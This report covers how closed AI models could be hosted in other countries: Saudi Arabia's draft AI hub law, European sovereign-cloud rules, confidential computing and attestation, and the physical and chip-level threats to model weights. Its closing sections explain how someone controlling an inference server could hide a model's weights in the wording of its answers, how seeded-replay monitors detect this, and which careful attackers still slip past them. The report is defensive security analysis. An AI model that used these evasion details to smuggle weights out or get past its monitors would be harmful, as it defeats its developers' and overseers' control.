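Saudi Arabia has proposed a domestic law that would allow data embassies on a commercial scale. The Communications, Space and Technology Commission, the telecoms regulator, consulted on the draft Global AI Hub Law for a month from 14 April 2025. The law has not taken effect. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* describes it as still a draft, as did the World Economic Forum in May 2026. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (July 2026) does not include it in a list of recent Saudi instruments. If the government adopts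 the law, it will take effect 60 days after publication in the official gazette.

Despite its title, the draft regulates "hubs" rather than AI models. A hub is a data centre or a physically separate part of one, and the draft divides hubs into three types.

**Private hubs** are closest to the Estonian model. A foreign state, the "guest country", signs an agreement with Saudi Arabia and uses the hub only for itself, under its own law. According to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with 'AI hub' law*, the agreement would set out immunities for the staff, premises, communications, data and technology. O'Connell (2025) writes in *KSA* that Saudi authorities could enter only to deal with critical threats, such as a fire or a national emergency. The hub's protection would depend largely on who may declare such an emergency. A private hub would suit a US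 agency running a model for its own staff, but not a company selling a model to Saudi hospitals.

**Extended hubs** let a private operator run the site, again under the guest country's law. The operator and the guest country each need an agreement with the Saudi side, and the guest country must guarantee that the operator follows the rules. Lawyers disagree about whom the hub may serve. O'Connell describes it as hosting data for the guest country, while Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) describes an operator that hosts for itself or its own subscribers. The regulator's announcement (CST, 2025) supports the broader reading, since it aims this type at major AI and cloud companies with customers worldwide.

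It is also unclear who could enter an extended hub. Yates (2025), in *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law*, reads the draft as applying the private-hub rules to extended hubs unless the parties agree otherwise, which would keep Saudi inspectors out except in emergencies. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) finds the wording on privileges less clear for extended hubs than for private ones. Before delivering any weights, a developer would want the agreement to settle who may enter.

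**Virtual hubs** need no treaty. A company incorporated in Saudi Arabia runs the site with the regulator's approval, and customers' content falls under the law of an approved foreign state where the customer lives or is incorporated. Courts in that state could order the provider to produce or preserve the content, and Saudi authorities would help enforce those courts' final orders. The published summaries mention no diplomatic-style immunity for the building, so Saudi officials could presumably enter under ordinary law. Saudi Arabia would keep the right to "take action" if it "reasonably considers" that the hosting or processing could harm the kingdom or another state, or interfere in another state's internal affairs.

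The definition of a customer could therefore determine which law covers a prompt. Customer content includes whatever an organisation "or its end users" store or process in the hub. If a Saudi hospital bought access directly from the Saudi provider, the hospital would be the customer and would have no foreign home state whose law could apply. But if an American developer rented the hub and sold the hospital access to its model, the developer might be the customer and the hospital its end user. US law could then cover the hospital's prompts even though they were stored and processed in Riyadh.

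Another Saudi proposal covers only where data is stored. *Saudi Arabia Proposes Significant Data Protection Changes* (National Law Review, 2026) describes draft rules under which organisations "shall store Personal Data within the Kingdom". Comments were due by 5 November. A foreign-law hub in Riyadh would seem to meet this storage requirement while giving a foreign court power over the same records, so the government would have to say which rule prevails.

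The Council of Ministers could end the arrangement for any of the three types of hub to protect national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations with the guest country ceased. Private and extended hubs would keep their privileges for the period set in the treaty. Virtual hubs would have a 120-day transition, which Pinsent Masons says the termination notice could extend. A developer could remove its weights in that time if the host cooperated. The risk is greatest when the two governments have fallen out, because the host then has the least reason to keep its promise.

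### What an embassy gives each side

An embassy addresses the fear that the host government will use its legal powers to seize the weights, a risk that ordinary contracts handle badly. It may also reassure the developer's government. Computer Weekly reported in May 2025 that analysts and industry insiders expected the Saudi law to help the kingdom obtain restricted American chips. Exporters would still need any licences that US law requires, and immunity from search would not stop a bribed technician or a foreign intelligence service.

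The host loses much of its ability to check compliance if its inspectors cannot enter the data centre, because they cannot see whether the operator copies prompts to the developer or uses spare chips to train a model. In an extended hub, Saudi Arabia would have the guest government's guarantee that the operator complies, but that guarantee is worth little if the host mainly worries that the same government will demand the data.

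The World Economic Forum's framework, published in May 2026, suggests some ways to restore oversight without opening the whole site. It lists five areas on which the countries must agree: political commitment, the legal basis, data management, technical safeguards and operating rules. The parties should log every request for access or disclosure from the host state or third parties. An independent body, such as a joint commission, should regularly review audit results and telemetry. The framework also recommends confidential computing for sensitive work, permission to encrypt data without giving keys to intermediaries, and rehearsed plans for moving to another provider.

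These proposals mainly protect a guest that keeps its data abroad. Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* (2026) summarises a January 2026 Davos session at which Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, gave the usual reason for doing so, which is that countries that want to use AI may lack the water and energy for enough data centres. With a foreign model, the host needs many of the same protections against its guest. A treaty could give the host a seat on the joint commission and require a record of demands from the guest's own government as well. It could also let inspectors check the network boundary for outgoing data without handling the weights. Without such clauses, the host would give up its right to search in exchange for local jobs and faster service.

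### The European alternative

European sovereign-cloud rules limit who can control the provider and are meant to keep foreign governments away from the data. The clearest example is SecNumCloud, a certificate issued by France's cybersecurity agency. Under the 2022 version, the provider must have its headquarters in the EU. A single non-EU company may hold no more than 24% of its capital or voting rights, and all such companies together no more than 39%. Foreign suppliers may provide technology, but they must not be able to access customers' data. S3NS, which the French defence company Thales controls, offers Google's cloud technology under these conditions.

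The EU has not agreed on a limit of this kind for everyone. Early drafts of an EU-wide cloud certificate included protection from foreign law at the highest level, but a draft of March 2024 dropped it. In October 2025 the European Commission published a framework for its own purchases that scores providers on eight aspects of sovereignty, including ownership, applicable law and supply chains. The Data Act also requires cloud providers to take measures to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data when access would break EU or national law.

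Ownership limits are easier to check than promises about data. An inspector can read the share register and find out who appoints the directors and who holds administrator accounts. The limits also weaken the legal basis for a CLOUD Act order, because an American supplier with a minority stake and no access to prompts has little data it could be forced to hand over. Some risk remains if the European provider does business in the United States and so falls under American jurisdiction.

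For a developer with secret weights, the French approach has the opposite effect to an embassy, because Anthropic or OpenAI would have to deliver its model to a company it could not control, in a building that French authorities could search. A host in Indonesia or Brazil that copied the French ownership limits would also lose the exemption for data centres with US owners in the November 2026 chip rule. Even if both governments accepted the arrangement, the operator's engineers could copy the weights unless the hardware prevented it.

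## Can protected hardware hide the weights from the host and the prompts from the developer?

Data centres routinely encrypt files on their disks and messages on their networks. But a chip has to decrypt data to compute with them, and anyone with full control of the server can then copy weights and prompts from its memory. Homomorphic encryption would avoid this by computing on data that stay encrypted, but it is not yet practical for models of today's size, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs. The paper instead sets out a design based on confidential computing.

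Confidential computing relies on an enclave, a part of the machine whose memory the hardware blocks all other software from accessing, including the operating system and the administrator's tools. The hardware also disables the debugging functions that would let someone observe the program as it runs. It can sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program loaded in the enclave.

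Processors (CPUs) have offered enclaves for about a decade. Language models do most of their arithmetic on accelerators, mainly graphics chips (GPUs), so a CPU enclave alone would leave the weights readable in the GPU's memory. According to Jang's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, NVIDIA's H100 became the first GPU with its own protection in July 2023.

### How one request travels

Suppose that an Indian company runs the data centre and a foreign developer supplies a closed model. The developer encrypts the weights and stores the encrypted file with the operator, who can copy the file but not read it. In the white paper's design, the rest happens as follows:

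1. The operator starts the program that will run the model. As the machine loads each piece of software, the hardware computes its hash, called a measurement. Changing one line of the program changes the measurement.
2. The enclave creates a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key, which never leaves the enclave, can decrypt it.
3. The hardware puts the measurements and the public key into one document and signs it with a key that the chip maker built in.
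4. The developer's key service, a server that controls the key to the weights, checks the signature and compares the measurements with those of the approved program. If they match, it encrypts the weights' key with the enclave's public key and sends it over. The operator carries this message but cannot open it.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights and loads the model.
6. The user's software requests the same signed document, makes its own checks and encrypts the prompt so that only the enclave can read it.
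7. The enclave runs the model, encrypts the answer for the user and sends it back.

The signature in step 3 ties the public key to a particular program. Without it, the operator could hand out its own public key and read everything the developer and the user sent.

The CPU and the GPU usually each have an enclave. The CPU's enclave decrypts the data, re-encrypts them for the GPU and sends them to it. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that the company's verification service checks the evidence from both chips together. The handshake normally happens once, when the system starts, so it does not delay individual requests.

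### Protecting the model does not protect the prompts

Step 4 protects the weights and step 6 protects the prompts. A system can include one without the other. The white paper also describes a simpler version in which the user's encryption ends at the operator's ordinary server, which forwards the readable prompt to the enclave. The weights stay hidden, but the operator sees every prompt. A host government that trusts its local operator might accept this, but it would still need to know whether the enclave sends prompts to the developer.

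A buyer should ask which secret a "confidential" system protects. For example, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes "Confidential Bare-Metal", in which an AI developer operates and verifies dedicated machines on someone else's premises, and the owner of the premises cannot access what they process. This suits a developer that wants to protect its weights. But the developer also controls the software that handles the prompts, so the host gains nothing unless users can check that software.

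Vendors already sell closed models that run in customers' own buildings. IT-Online's *Nvidia brings agentic AI reasoning to Google Cloud* (2025) reports that Google would offer its Gemini models this way on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, with a promise that nobody could view the customer's prompts or tamper with the model. Dell and SpaceXAI have a similar arrangement. These offers show that developers will put secret weights in other people's buildings under some conditions, although the weights are at less risk in a bank's server room than in a data centre whose host government might want them.

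### What attestation proves

A valid attestation proves that a genuine chip loaded a program with a particular hash, but not that the program is harmless. A program with a valid attestation could go through all seven steps and also save each prompt in a log that only the developer can decrypt.

The program may also contain mistakes that let an attacker in. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists two risks that the technique does not cover: application flaws, and loss of service, since whoever runs the machines can always switch them off.

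Attestation offers better evidence of compliance with the exporter's inference-only rule than the logs that auditors would have used under the 2025 diffusion rule. If the key service releases the weights only to a program that has no training function, the operator cannot fine-tune them unless someone breaks the hardware's protections. But the attestation covers only the machines that ask for the key, so the operator could still train a different model on other chips in the same data centre.

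To satisfy the host's inference-only rule, the approved program must not store prompts, and it may send their contents only to the user, in its answers. The host can verify this only by reading the code.

### How the host can review the code

Pattern Labs and Anthropic accept that every party needs to be able to audit the program. In the two arrangements they describe, the developer and the operator either share the source code between them or publish it so that users can read it too. A host government could ask for something in between, where its inspectors read the code under a confidentiality agreement and tell local users which version they have approved.

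The machine runs a compiled file built from the source code, so reading the source code is not enough. A developer that builds the file could add a function that copies prompts, and an operator that builds it could add one that copies weights. The white paper's preferred remedy is a reproducible build, a process that always turns the same source code into exactly the same file. The developer publishes its file, the host builds its own from the code it has read, and the two compare hashes. If the hashes match and the same hash appears in the signed attestation, the host knows that the machine has loaded a file built from the code its inspectors read.

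Each stage of the build has to be reproducible, including packaging the program with the other software it needs. If that is impractical, specialists can use analysis tools to compare the finished file with the source code, or a third party can build the file and vouch for it. Both alternatives give the host less certainty than a reproducible build.

The developer can allow this review because the program doesn't have to contain its secrets. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic loader, which can run many different models. The weights and the architecture (the arrangement of the model's calculations) arrive separately as encrypted data. For the toy model that estimates flat prices, the public program would contain the instruction "multiply each input by its weight and add the results", while the numbers 2 and 10 would stay encrypted until they reached the enclave. Leaving secrets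 out of the program also protects the developer from the operator, who has a copy of the program and could reverse-engineer it.

This separation may be harder to keep with a leading commercial model. Developers also compete on how cheaply they run their models, and some of their methods are in the code that the host would want to read. A developer could move this code into the encrypted part, but then the host could not review it. One compromise is for the public program to confine the secret code, letting it receive a prompt and return an answer but not reach the network or the disk. The inspectors would then need to review only the public program, though they would have to be sure that the confinement works. The weights could still leak through the answers.

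The amount of code in the enclave is also a problem. Besides the program itself, the enclave contains an operating system and often large third-party libraries, such as PyTorch. A flaw in any of them could expose both sides' secrets. The white paper advises starting from an empty system and adding only what the program needs.

Every change to the program produces a new hash, which users' software must be told to accept. If it accepts only versions that the host has reviewed, an urgent security fix may have to wait for the inspectors, but if it accepts any version that the developer approves, the host's review has little value. A generic loader helps because the developer can supply a new model without changing the program. Both sides also have to withdraw approval from old versions with known flaws, or an attacker could run one and use the flaw to obtain the weights.

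### Who controls the key to the weights

The key service controls which machines can run the model, so its location affects both security and continuity of supply. The cloud operator's own key system is the most convenient place for it, but the operator, or an intruder who took over the developer's account there, could then bypass the rules and decrypt the weights.

The developer can avoid this by running the key service on its own machines. It then has to secure a connection across the border and check attestations correctly, which the white paper calls a challenging engineering task. The host would again face the dependence that the June 2026 order exposed, because the developer could refuse the key the next time a machine restarted.

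The key can also stay inside the enclave that runs the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research institute RAND, defines five levels of protection. The top two, meant to withstand state-backed attackers, require this arrangement. Keeping the key in the enclave would let the host continue running the model through a suspension. But some current systems give an enclave no permanent storage, so the key is lost when the enclave stops, and a power cut could have the same effect as a government order.

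### Which chips support it

The technique is far from universal. The table combines NVIDIA's documentation with Jang's survey of other makers, which describes the position in early 2026.

| Chip | Protection built into the accelerator | Scope or substitute |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper (H100) | Yes | Not suited to large-scale training |
| NVIDIA Blackwell (B200, B300) | Yes | Up to 8 GPUs, with encrypted links between them |
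| NVIDIA Rubin | Yes | Up to 72 GPUs in one rack |
| AMD Instinct | No | The CPU's enclave extends to the GPU |
| Google TPU | No | Enclaves on the CPU only |
| AWS Trainium and Inferentia | No | Amazon's own system isolates customers from one another and from its staff |

Extending a CPU's enclave to an accelerator is weaker than protecting the accelerator itself. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat extending the enclave as a fallback and say it is not airtight.

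A host that requires full protection is therefore largely limited to NVIDIA chips. Anthropic runs its models on NVIDIA, Google and Amazon chips. If AWS answers Indian requests on Amazon's Trainium chips, the design in Anthropic's white paper is not fully available on those chips.

The model must also fit in the GPUs' memory. A B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so eight hold 1,464 gigabytes. A model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs 2,000 gigabytes and would not fit. Rubin racks would solve this, but they are new. VentureBeat describes the 72-GPU version, announced in January 2026, as the first system to protect a whole rack. CoreWeave, a US cloud company, said in October 2026 that it still only intended to offer Rubin's protection, beginning with selected dedicated machines.

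A host also has no official standard to cite in a contract. Jang (2025) told the US Commerce Department in *American AI Exports Program Comments* that no US government guidance or international standard covered protected accelerators. China's national framework for confidential computing, in force since August 2025, did not cover them either.

### What it costs in speed

Protection now slows models only slightly if engineers tune the software. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models on one server with eight B200s, with the protection on and then off, and changed nothing else. With protection on, MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights, produced about 3% less text per second on eight GPUs and 1.5% less on four.

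Standard software lost 30–40% of its performance in some set-ups, because protection slows the exchanges between CPU and GPU. Each instruction the CPU sends takes about 12 microseconds longer. A test program that sent 181 instructions one by one for each step took 2.4 times as long with protection on. When the program bundled the instructions into one package, protection added only 4% to its running time.

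The loss also depends on the length of the answers. On eight GPUs, it was about 14% for answers of 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) but 1% for answers of 2,048 tokens. The loss would therefore be larger for a bank that uses a model to write short fraud alerts than for a ministry that uses it to draft reports.

NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of unprotected speed. Its own measurements on the newer B300 show losses between 1.0% and 7.5%, depending on the number of simultaneous requests and prompt length. Both sources have an interest in the results, since NVIDIA sells the chips and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai. But their figures broadly agree, and a host can easily repeat the test. The figures cover only speed, and Asad and Grunseid state that they did not examine whether the protection works.

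Training on eight protected GPUs was 10–13% slower at standard precision, which is too little to stop anyone from doing it. Protection also makes it harder for an inspector to distinguish training from inference. It disables the GPU's detailed performance measurements, because these could reveal secrets, so the inspector has to measure from outside the chip.

### The host owns the building

Enclave vendors mainly consider attackers who work through software, such as a dishonest administrator or another customer on the same server. Their guarantees often exclude anyone who can open the machine and attach equipment to it. In locally run hosting, the operator has this access every day. Researchers have published physical weaknesses in protected hardware from more than one chip maker.

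In her comment to the Commerce Department, Jang claims that the technique can protect weights abroad even when local operators or state actors have physical access. She is more cautious in her later explainer, where she notes that RAND requires protection against physical attack from its fourth level upwards and found that current GPUs lacked it. She adds that the H100 controls access to its memory but does not encrypt the contents. The explainer is the better guide for a developer deciding whether to send its weights abroad.

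A developer has reason to be strict. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that a thief may need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model. A data centre might have thousands of them.

The obvious response is to guard the building better. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for RAND's top security level, calls for construction to US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, entrances that stop one person from following another in, and shielded racks that block stray radio signals. It would also require accelerators that run only signed code and keep protecting the weights while under physical attack, which is more than RAND found in existing GPUs.

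Such a building protects the weights only if the developer can trust the guards. If the host supplies the guards, its government can order them to stand aside. If the developer supplies them, the site begins to resemble a data embassy, and the host's inspectors may find it hard to get in.

### Seals and enclosures

A cheaper approach is to make tampering visible. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes fitting existing data centres with tamper-evident enclosures that use seals, locks and cameras. It estimates that adapting existing methods would take 2–10 person-years and that sites could have the enclosures within one to three years. Ideally, an outside team would first try to defeat them.

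By the time the developer finds a broken seal, a theft may already have happened. The arrangement therefore depends on deterrence, which works best when the host expects to need the developer's next model. Deterrence is weak against a host that needs only one model or expects to lose access anyway.

An enclosure can also respond to tampering. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which each AI chip sits in a sealed case with a second processor that can check and enforce rules about the chip's work. If sensors detect an attempt to open the case, the device erases its secrets, including its signing key, and can destroy the chip. This would stop a thief if the sensors detected the attempt in time. But a false alarm could shut down a service that the host's banks depend on, and the host would also want proof that nobody abroad could trigger the erasure.

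Both sides can also watch the site together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates joint monitoring of a data centre's perimeter and entrances as highly feasible in under two years, and says existing fences and cameras would probably suffice. But this estimate is about chip theft, and chips are large enough for a guard to notice. Weights fit on a few disks, so protecting them is probably much harder.

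*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) extends the idea to the equipment that inspectors would use to check a site. Each side would vet the devices, and inspectors would regularly open a random sample of the sealed enclosures. Each side would also apply its own security measures to a separate group of trusted computers that analyse the results. Someone could still bribe a guard or technician. Companies already accept that risk when they keep secrets in their own data centres, but a developer operating abroad would have less power to investigate and punish the people involved.

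### The chip maker signs the evidence

The second main objection is that the host may not trust the chip makers, whose signatures every check in the seven steps depends on. NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each GPU during manufacture, and its online service compares the chip's report with reference values for a genuine, unmodified chip. The CPU enclaves that work with these GPUs come from Intel or AMD. All three companies are American, so a host that distrusts Anthropic because the US government can give it orders has the same reason to distrust them.

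If the US government obtained the signing keys, it could forge an attestation for a machine that isn't a real enclave, and users would encrypt their prompts for that machine. A hidden weakness in the chip's design would be even harder to find. The host could check signatures with its own software to avoid depending on NVIDIA's online service, but it would still have to trust the keys and the design. The developer will usually be comfortable with a chip maker from its own country, but the developer of a Chinese model running on an American chip would share the host's worry.

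How much this matters depends on whom the host fears. A developer that wanted to secretly collect prompts for training would need the chip maker's help to forge an attestation, and NVIDIA would risk its whole business by giving it. A host worried only about that does not need a chip that can resist American intelligence. A defence ministry has to assume that a government could secretly compel the chip maker to help, so it would be safer running an open-weight model on machines with no outside connection.

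### Chips that both sides can trust

Aarne and Petrie suggest several ways to reduce dependence on one country's chip maker. They designed these for agreements between major powers, but most also apply to a hosted model.

The simplest option is an open design for the security parts of the chip, as in the existing projects OpenTitan and Caliptra. Experts from every country could examine the design and demand a reason for each choice, but they could still miss subtle weaknesses. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards, even though both were public.

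Countries that cannot agree on one design could combine two. Everything would pass through two security processors, one from each rival bloc, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A back door in one processor would be useless without a matching one in the other. Each bloc could also build its own enclosure, with one placed inside the other. This could appeal to a country such as India or Brazil, which could trust the device without trusting either bloc, as long as the blocs did not collude.

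A sound design does not help if the factory makes something different. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose cameras and representatives of both sides in the factories, random allocation of finished devices to customers, and detailed testing of perhaps one device in a thousand. If inspectors test a random share *p* of the devices and *n* of them are compromised, the chance of catching at least one is

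1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 1,000 devices are compromised and inspectors test one device in a thousand, the chance of catching at least one is about 63%, which would worry a government that wanted a back door in every server it exported. If only eight are compromised, enough for one server, the chance falls to 0.8%. Inspectors would have to test about 31% of all devices to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the eight. Sampling therefore protects the host against mass surveillance much better than it protects the developer against the theft of one model.

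Nobody sells a leading AI chip with two rival security processors, and a country that buys a few thousand GPUs cannot demand to have its own observers in the factory. Several hosts negotiating together might at least obtain an open design and the right to test chips. Until then, a host that doubts the chip maker needs evidence that does not depend on the AI chip's signature, such as records of traffic into and out of the data centre.

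## Can weights leave inside the model's answers, and can that be detected?

A thief who has access to the weights still has to get them out of the data centre, either on a physical device or over the network. The network is hard to guard because a site that sells inference has to send data out all day.

### RAND's five security levels

How much protection the weights need depends on who wants them. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, the RAND report introduced earlier, number their five levels of protection SL1 to SL5. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, by Roy Rinberg and colleagues, describes them by the attackers that each level can probably stop:

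| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | The most capable state hackers, in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable state hackers, when the target is a top priority |

If the host government has a strong intelligence service, the developer needs SL4, or SL5 if that service wants the model badly. Developers are probably some way short of both. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. This is an informed guess, because companies do not publish this information. It also describes developers' security in general, and a site in another country would be harder to secure.

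In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, also published by RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) expect only limited improvement from self-regulation. They think the best chance of defending against states is a law that requires audits, inspections and break-in tests by government experts. If one government's experts were to test a data centre in another country, the host government would need to agree.

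### Limits on outgoing traffic

Model weights are large, so limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them slows a theft. If a theft takes days instead of minutes, staff have time to notice and stop it. In May 2025 Anthropic announced preliminary limits of this kind. It lists them among its protections against non-state attackers, so they are not meant to stop a host government's intelligence service.

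The limit cannot be lower than the traffic customers need. Rinberg and colleagues consider a one-terabyte model and a service that sends out one terabyte a day. An attacker who could use all of that traffic would have the weights in one day. Customers would notice if every answer turned into gibberish, so a real attacker would have to use only part of the traffic or keep the answers readable.

Many national sites would be less busy. By the earlier calculation, an attacker would need six months to send a terabyte out of a site with 320 simultaneous users.

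The developer has to consider all its sites together, because an attacker who has broken into several could take a different part of the weights from each. Rinberg and colleagues give the extreme case of 10,000 servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights, a theft that could be over before anyone reacts. They contrast this with leaks that last for days or weeks, which staff can interrupt, and leaks so slow that the model is out of date before the thief has all of it. They aim to force attackers into the slowest kind.

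### How answers can carry hidden data

Steganography is hiding a message in something that looks ordinary. For example, if two people agree that "big" means 0 and "large" means 1, every sentence where either word would fit can carry one bit without other readers noticing.

Generating text involves constant choices of this kind, because several words could usually come next. Normally the software picks one at random, favouring the more likely words. An attacker who controls the inference server could instead choose words that encode the weights. An accomplice using the service as an ordinary customer would then collect the answers and decode them.

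Closing this channel would require shutting down the service. Protected hardware does not close it, because an enclave still has to send answers, and a flaw in its software might let an attacker influence their wording. Simple filters can look for long strings of numbers, or for text to which another language model assigns a low probability. They catch crude attempts, but Rinberg and colleagues expect a careful attacker to keep the text natural enough to pass.

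### Making the choice of words repeatable

A better defence is to make the random choices repeatable. Computers usually generate random numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Someone who has the model, the prompt and the seed can therefore work out which token the server should have chosen at each point.

Many systems choose tokens by the Gumbel-max method. For each candidate token *i*, the software calculates

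*z*ᵢ = *ℓ*ᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ

and picks the token with the highest total *z*. Here *ℓ* is the score that the model gives the token, *g* is a random number generated from the seed, and *T* is the "temperature", a setting that determines how much chance matters. The random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, which has the useful property that each token wins exactly as often as the model's probabilities require.

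Suppose that a model is describing a flat, the temperature is 1, and there are three candidates for the next word:

| Candidate | Model's score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| small | 2.00 | 0.30 | 2.30 |
| compact | 1.60 | 0.71 | 2.31 |
| tiny | 0.90 | −0.20 | 0.70 |

Over many seeds, sampling would produce "small" about 50% of the time, "compact" 33% and "tiny" 17%. This seed produces "compact". All three words would look natural to a reader, but a checker who knows the seed expects only "compact".

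The check that Rinberg and colleagues propose works as follows:

1. The server that connects the inference machines to the users logs every prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate trusted server picks some of these records at random.
3. It feeds each prompt and its complete answer into its own copy of the model. For every position it calculates which token the seed prescribes, given the words that actually came before.
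4. It measures how far the total for each returned token falls short of the winning total.
5. If the differences are too large or too frequent, the security team investigates.

In step 3 the trusted server reads the finished answer instead of writing a new one, because a single harmless difference would change everything after it. An answer that continues "the cat sat on" soon has little in common with one that continues "the cat sat beside". Reading is also faster than writing, because the chip can process all the positions at once. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, who developed the same scoring method alongside Rinberg's team, report in *DiFR* (2025) that it is three to five times faster. Checking all the answers would therefore take very roughly a fifth to a third of the computing power used to write them.

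Checking a random sample of answers is often enough. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. This works only if the attacker cannot predict which answers the server will check. The attacker must also be unable to choose the random seeds, because they could otherwise send messages that the replay would accept as honest.

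### Why honest machines disagree

The returned token can differ from the prescribed one even when nothing is wrong, because computers round their results, which makes the order of additions matter. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, so adding 4 to 1,000 twice still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010.

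The order in which AI chips add numbers depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests they are handling, and it can change a model's answer. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Qwen-3-235B answered the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different texts, although its software was set to always pick the highest-scoring token.

With a shared seed and the position-by-position check, far fewer differences remain. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Most of the others were cases where two tokens had nearly equal totals, such as "small" and "compact" in the example, which differ by only 0.01. A small rounding error could lead an honest machine to choose "small", but could hardly lead it to choose "tiny", whose total is 1.61 too low.

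How much the answers disagree depends on the whole system. Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's 4o-mini one prompt 1,000 times with the same seed, and the answers split at about 5% of the points where they could have diverged. When they ran a small Llama model on their own machine, where they controlled the load and the software, the figure was 0.2%. Commercial services may therefore be noisier than laboratory set-ups, which would make weights hidden in the answers harder to detect.

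### How much can still leak

Rinberg and colleagues use this to calculate a limit on hidden data by counting how many tokens the check would accept at each position. A position can carry no hidden data if the check accepts only one token, and one bit if it accepts two. The count does not require guessing how an attacker would encode the message, because it includes every token the check would accept.

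Their check sorts tokens into three classes. A token is "safe" if rounding could plausibly explain it. Any other token is "suspicious" if the model's scores place it among the top few candidates, and "dangerous" if not.

The tests covered four models with up to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a Chinese open-weight model, an attacker could use less than 0.5% of the channel's full capacity, while the check wrongly flagged 0.01% of honest tokens. The paper's introduction gives this second figure as 10^-2 percent, but its abstract gives 10^-2, which would be 1%.

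For the one-terabyte model, 0.5% of 1,000 gigabytes is 5 gigabytes a day, and 1,000 ÷ 5 = 200 days. The theft therefore takes more than 200 days instead of one, slightly longer than the six months that the 2025 US rule used as its test. At the site with 320 simultaneous users, it takes about a century instead of six months. (The paper gives the daily traffic as "1000Gb", which would normally mean gigabits, but its one-day starting point is correct only for gigabytes.)

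These times are minimums, since few attackers would use every available bit. But the 0.5% also seems to depend on how the security team treats suspicious tokens. If the cut-off is the model's top eight candidates, a suspicious token can carry up to three bits, compared with about 16 for a free choice from the whole vocabulary. An attacker who could send unlimited suspicious tokens would have almost a fifth of the full capacity. Someone therefore has to act when such tokens become unusually common, and Rinberg and colleagues left each company to decide when.

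### A test against simulated attacks

In October 2026, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr proposed a rule for combining the evidence and tested it on four open-weight models (*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*). Keri Warr of Anthropic is an author of all three studies of this method, so the studies do not independently confirm one another.

Harmless mismatches are common. Depending on the model, 41% to 87% of honest answers contained at least one, so an alarm that reacted to any mismatch would be useless. The monitor instead looks for mismatches where the top-scoring token was clearly ahead of the runner-up. Honest machines returned the wrong token about 10–40% of the time when the top two scores were closest, but less than 0.1% of the time when they were furthest apart.

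The monitor collects evidence in the way a gambler's stake grows. It starts with a stake of 1. After each answer it multiplies the stake by

1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*),

where *A* is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch in a sufficiently clear contest and 0 if it does not, *q* is an upper estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and *λ* is the size of the bet, which the monitor sets from earlier answers.

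Suppose *q* is 0.2 and *λ* is 2.5. An answer with such a mismatch multiplies the stake by 1 + 2.5 × 0.8 = 3, and an answer without one multiplies it by 1 − 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. On honest traffic the average factor is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, so the stake does not grow on average. If an attack puts a mismatch in every answer, the stake reaches 3^5 = 243 after five answers.

The alarm sounds when the stake reaches 200. A theorem from probability theory limits the chance that honest traffic reaches this level to 1 in 200, or 0.5%, however long the monitor runs. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for the risk that they have underestimated *q*, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. The actual monitor averages seven such stakes, each with a different definition of a clear contest.

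The tests covered two kinds of attacker. The simpler one cannot see the random numbers, so it does not know the trusted server's expected token. The stronger one knows the expected token and changes it only where an honest machine might also have produced a different one.

| Model | Simpler attacker: median number of answers before the alarm | Stronger attacker: share of attacks detected within 250 answers, by hidden bits per token |
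|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0% at 0.007; 46% at 0.018; 100% at 0.036 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0% at 0.010; 0% at 0.024; 2% at 0.046 |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 6% at 0.010; 100% at 0.026; 100% at 0.047 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0% at 0.007; 0% at 0.017; 0% at 0.030 |

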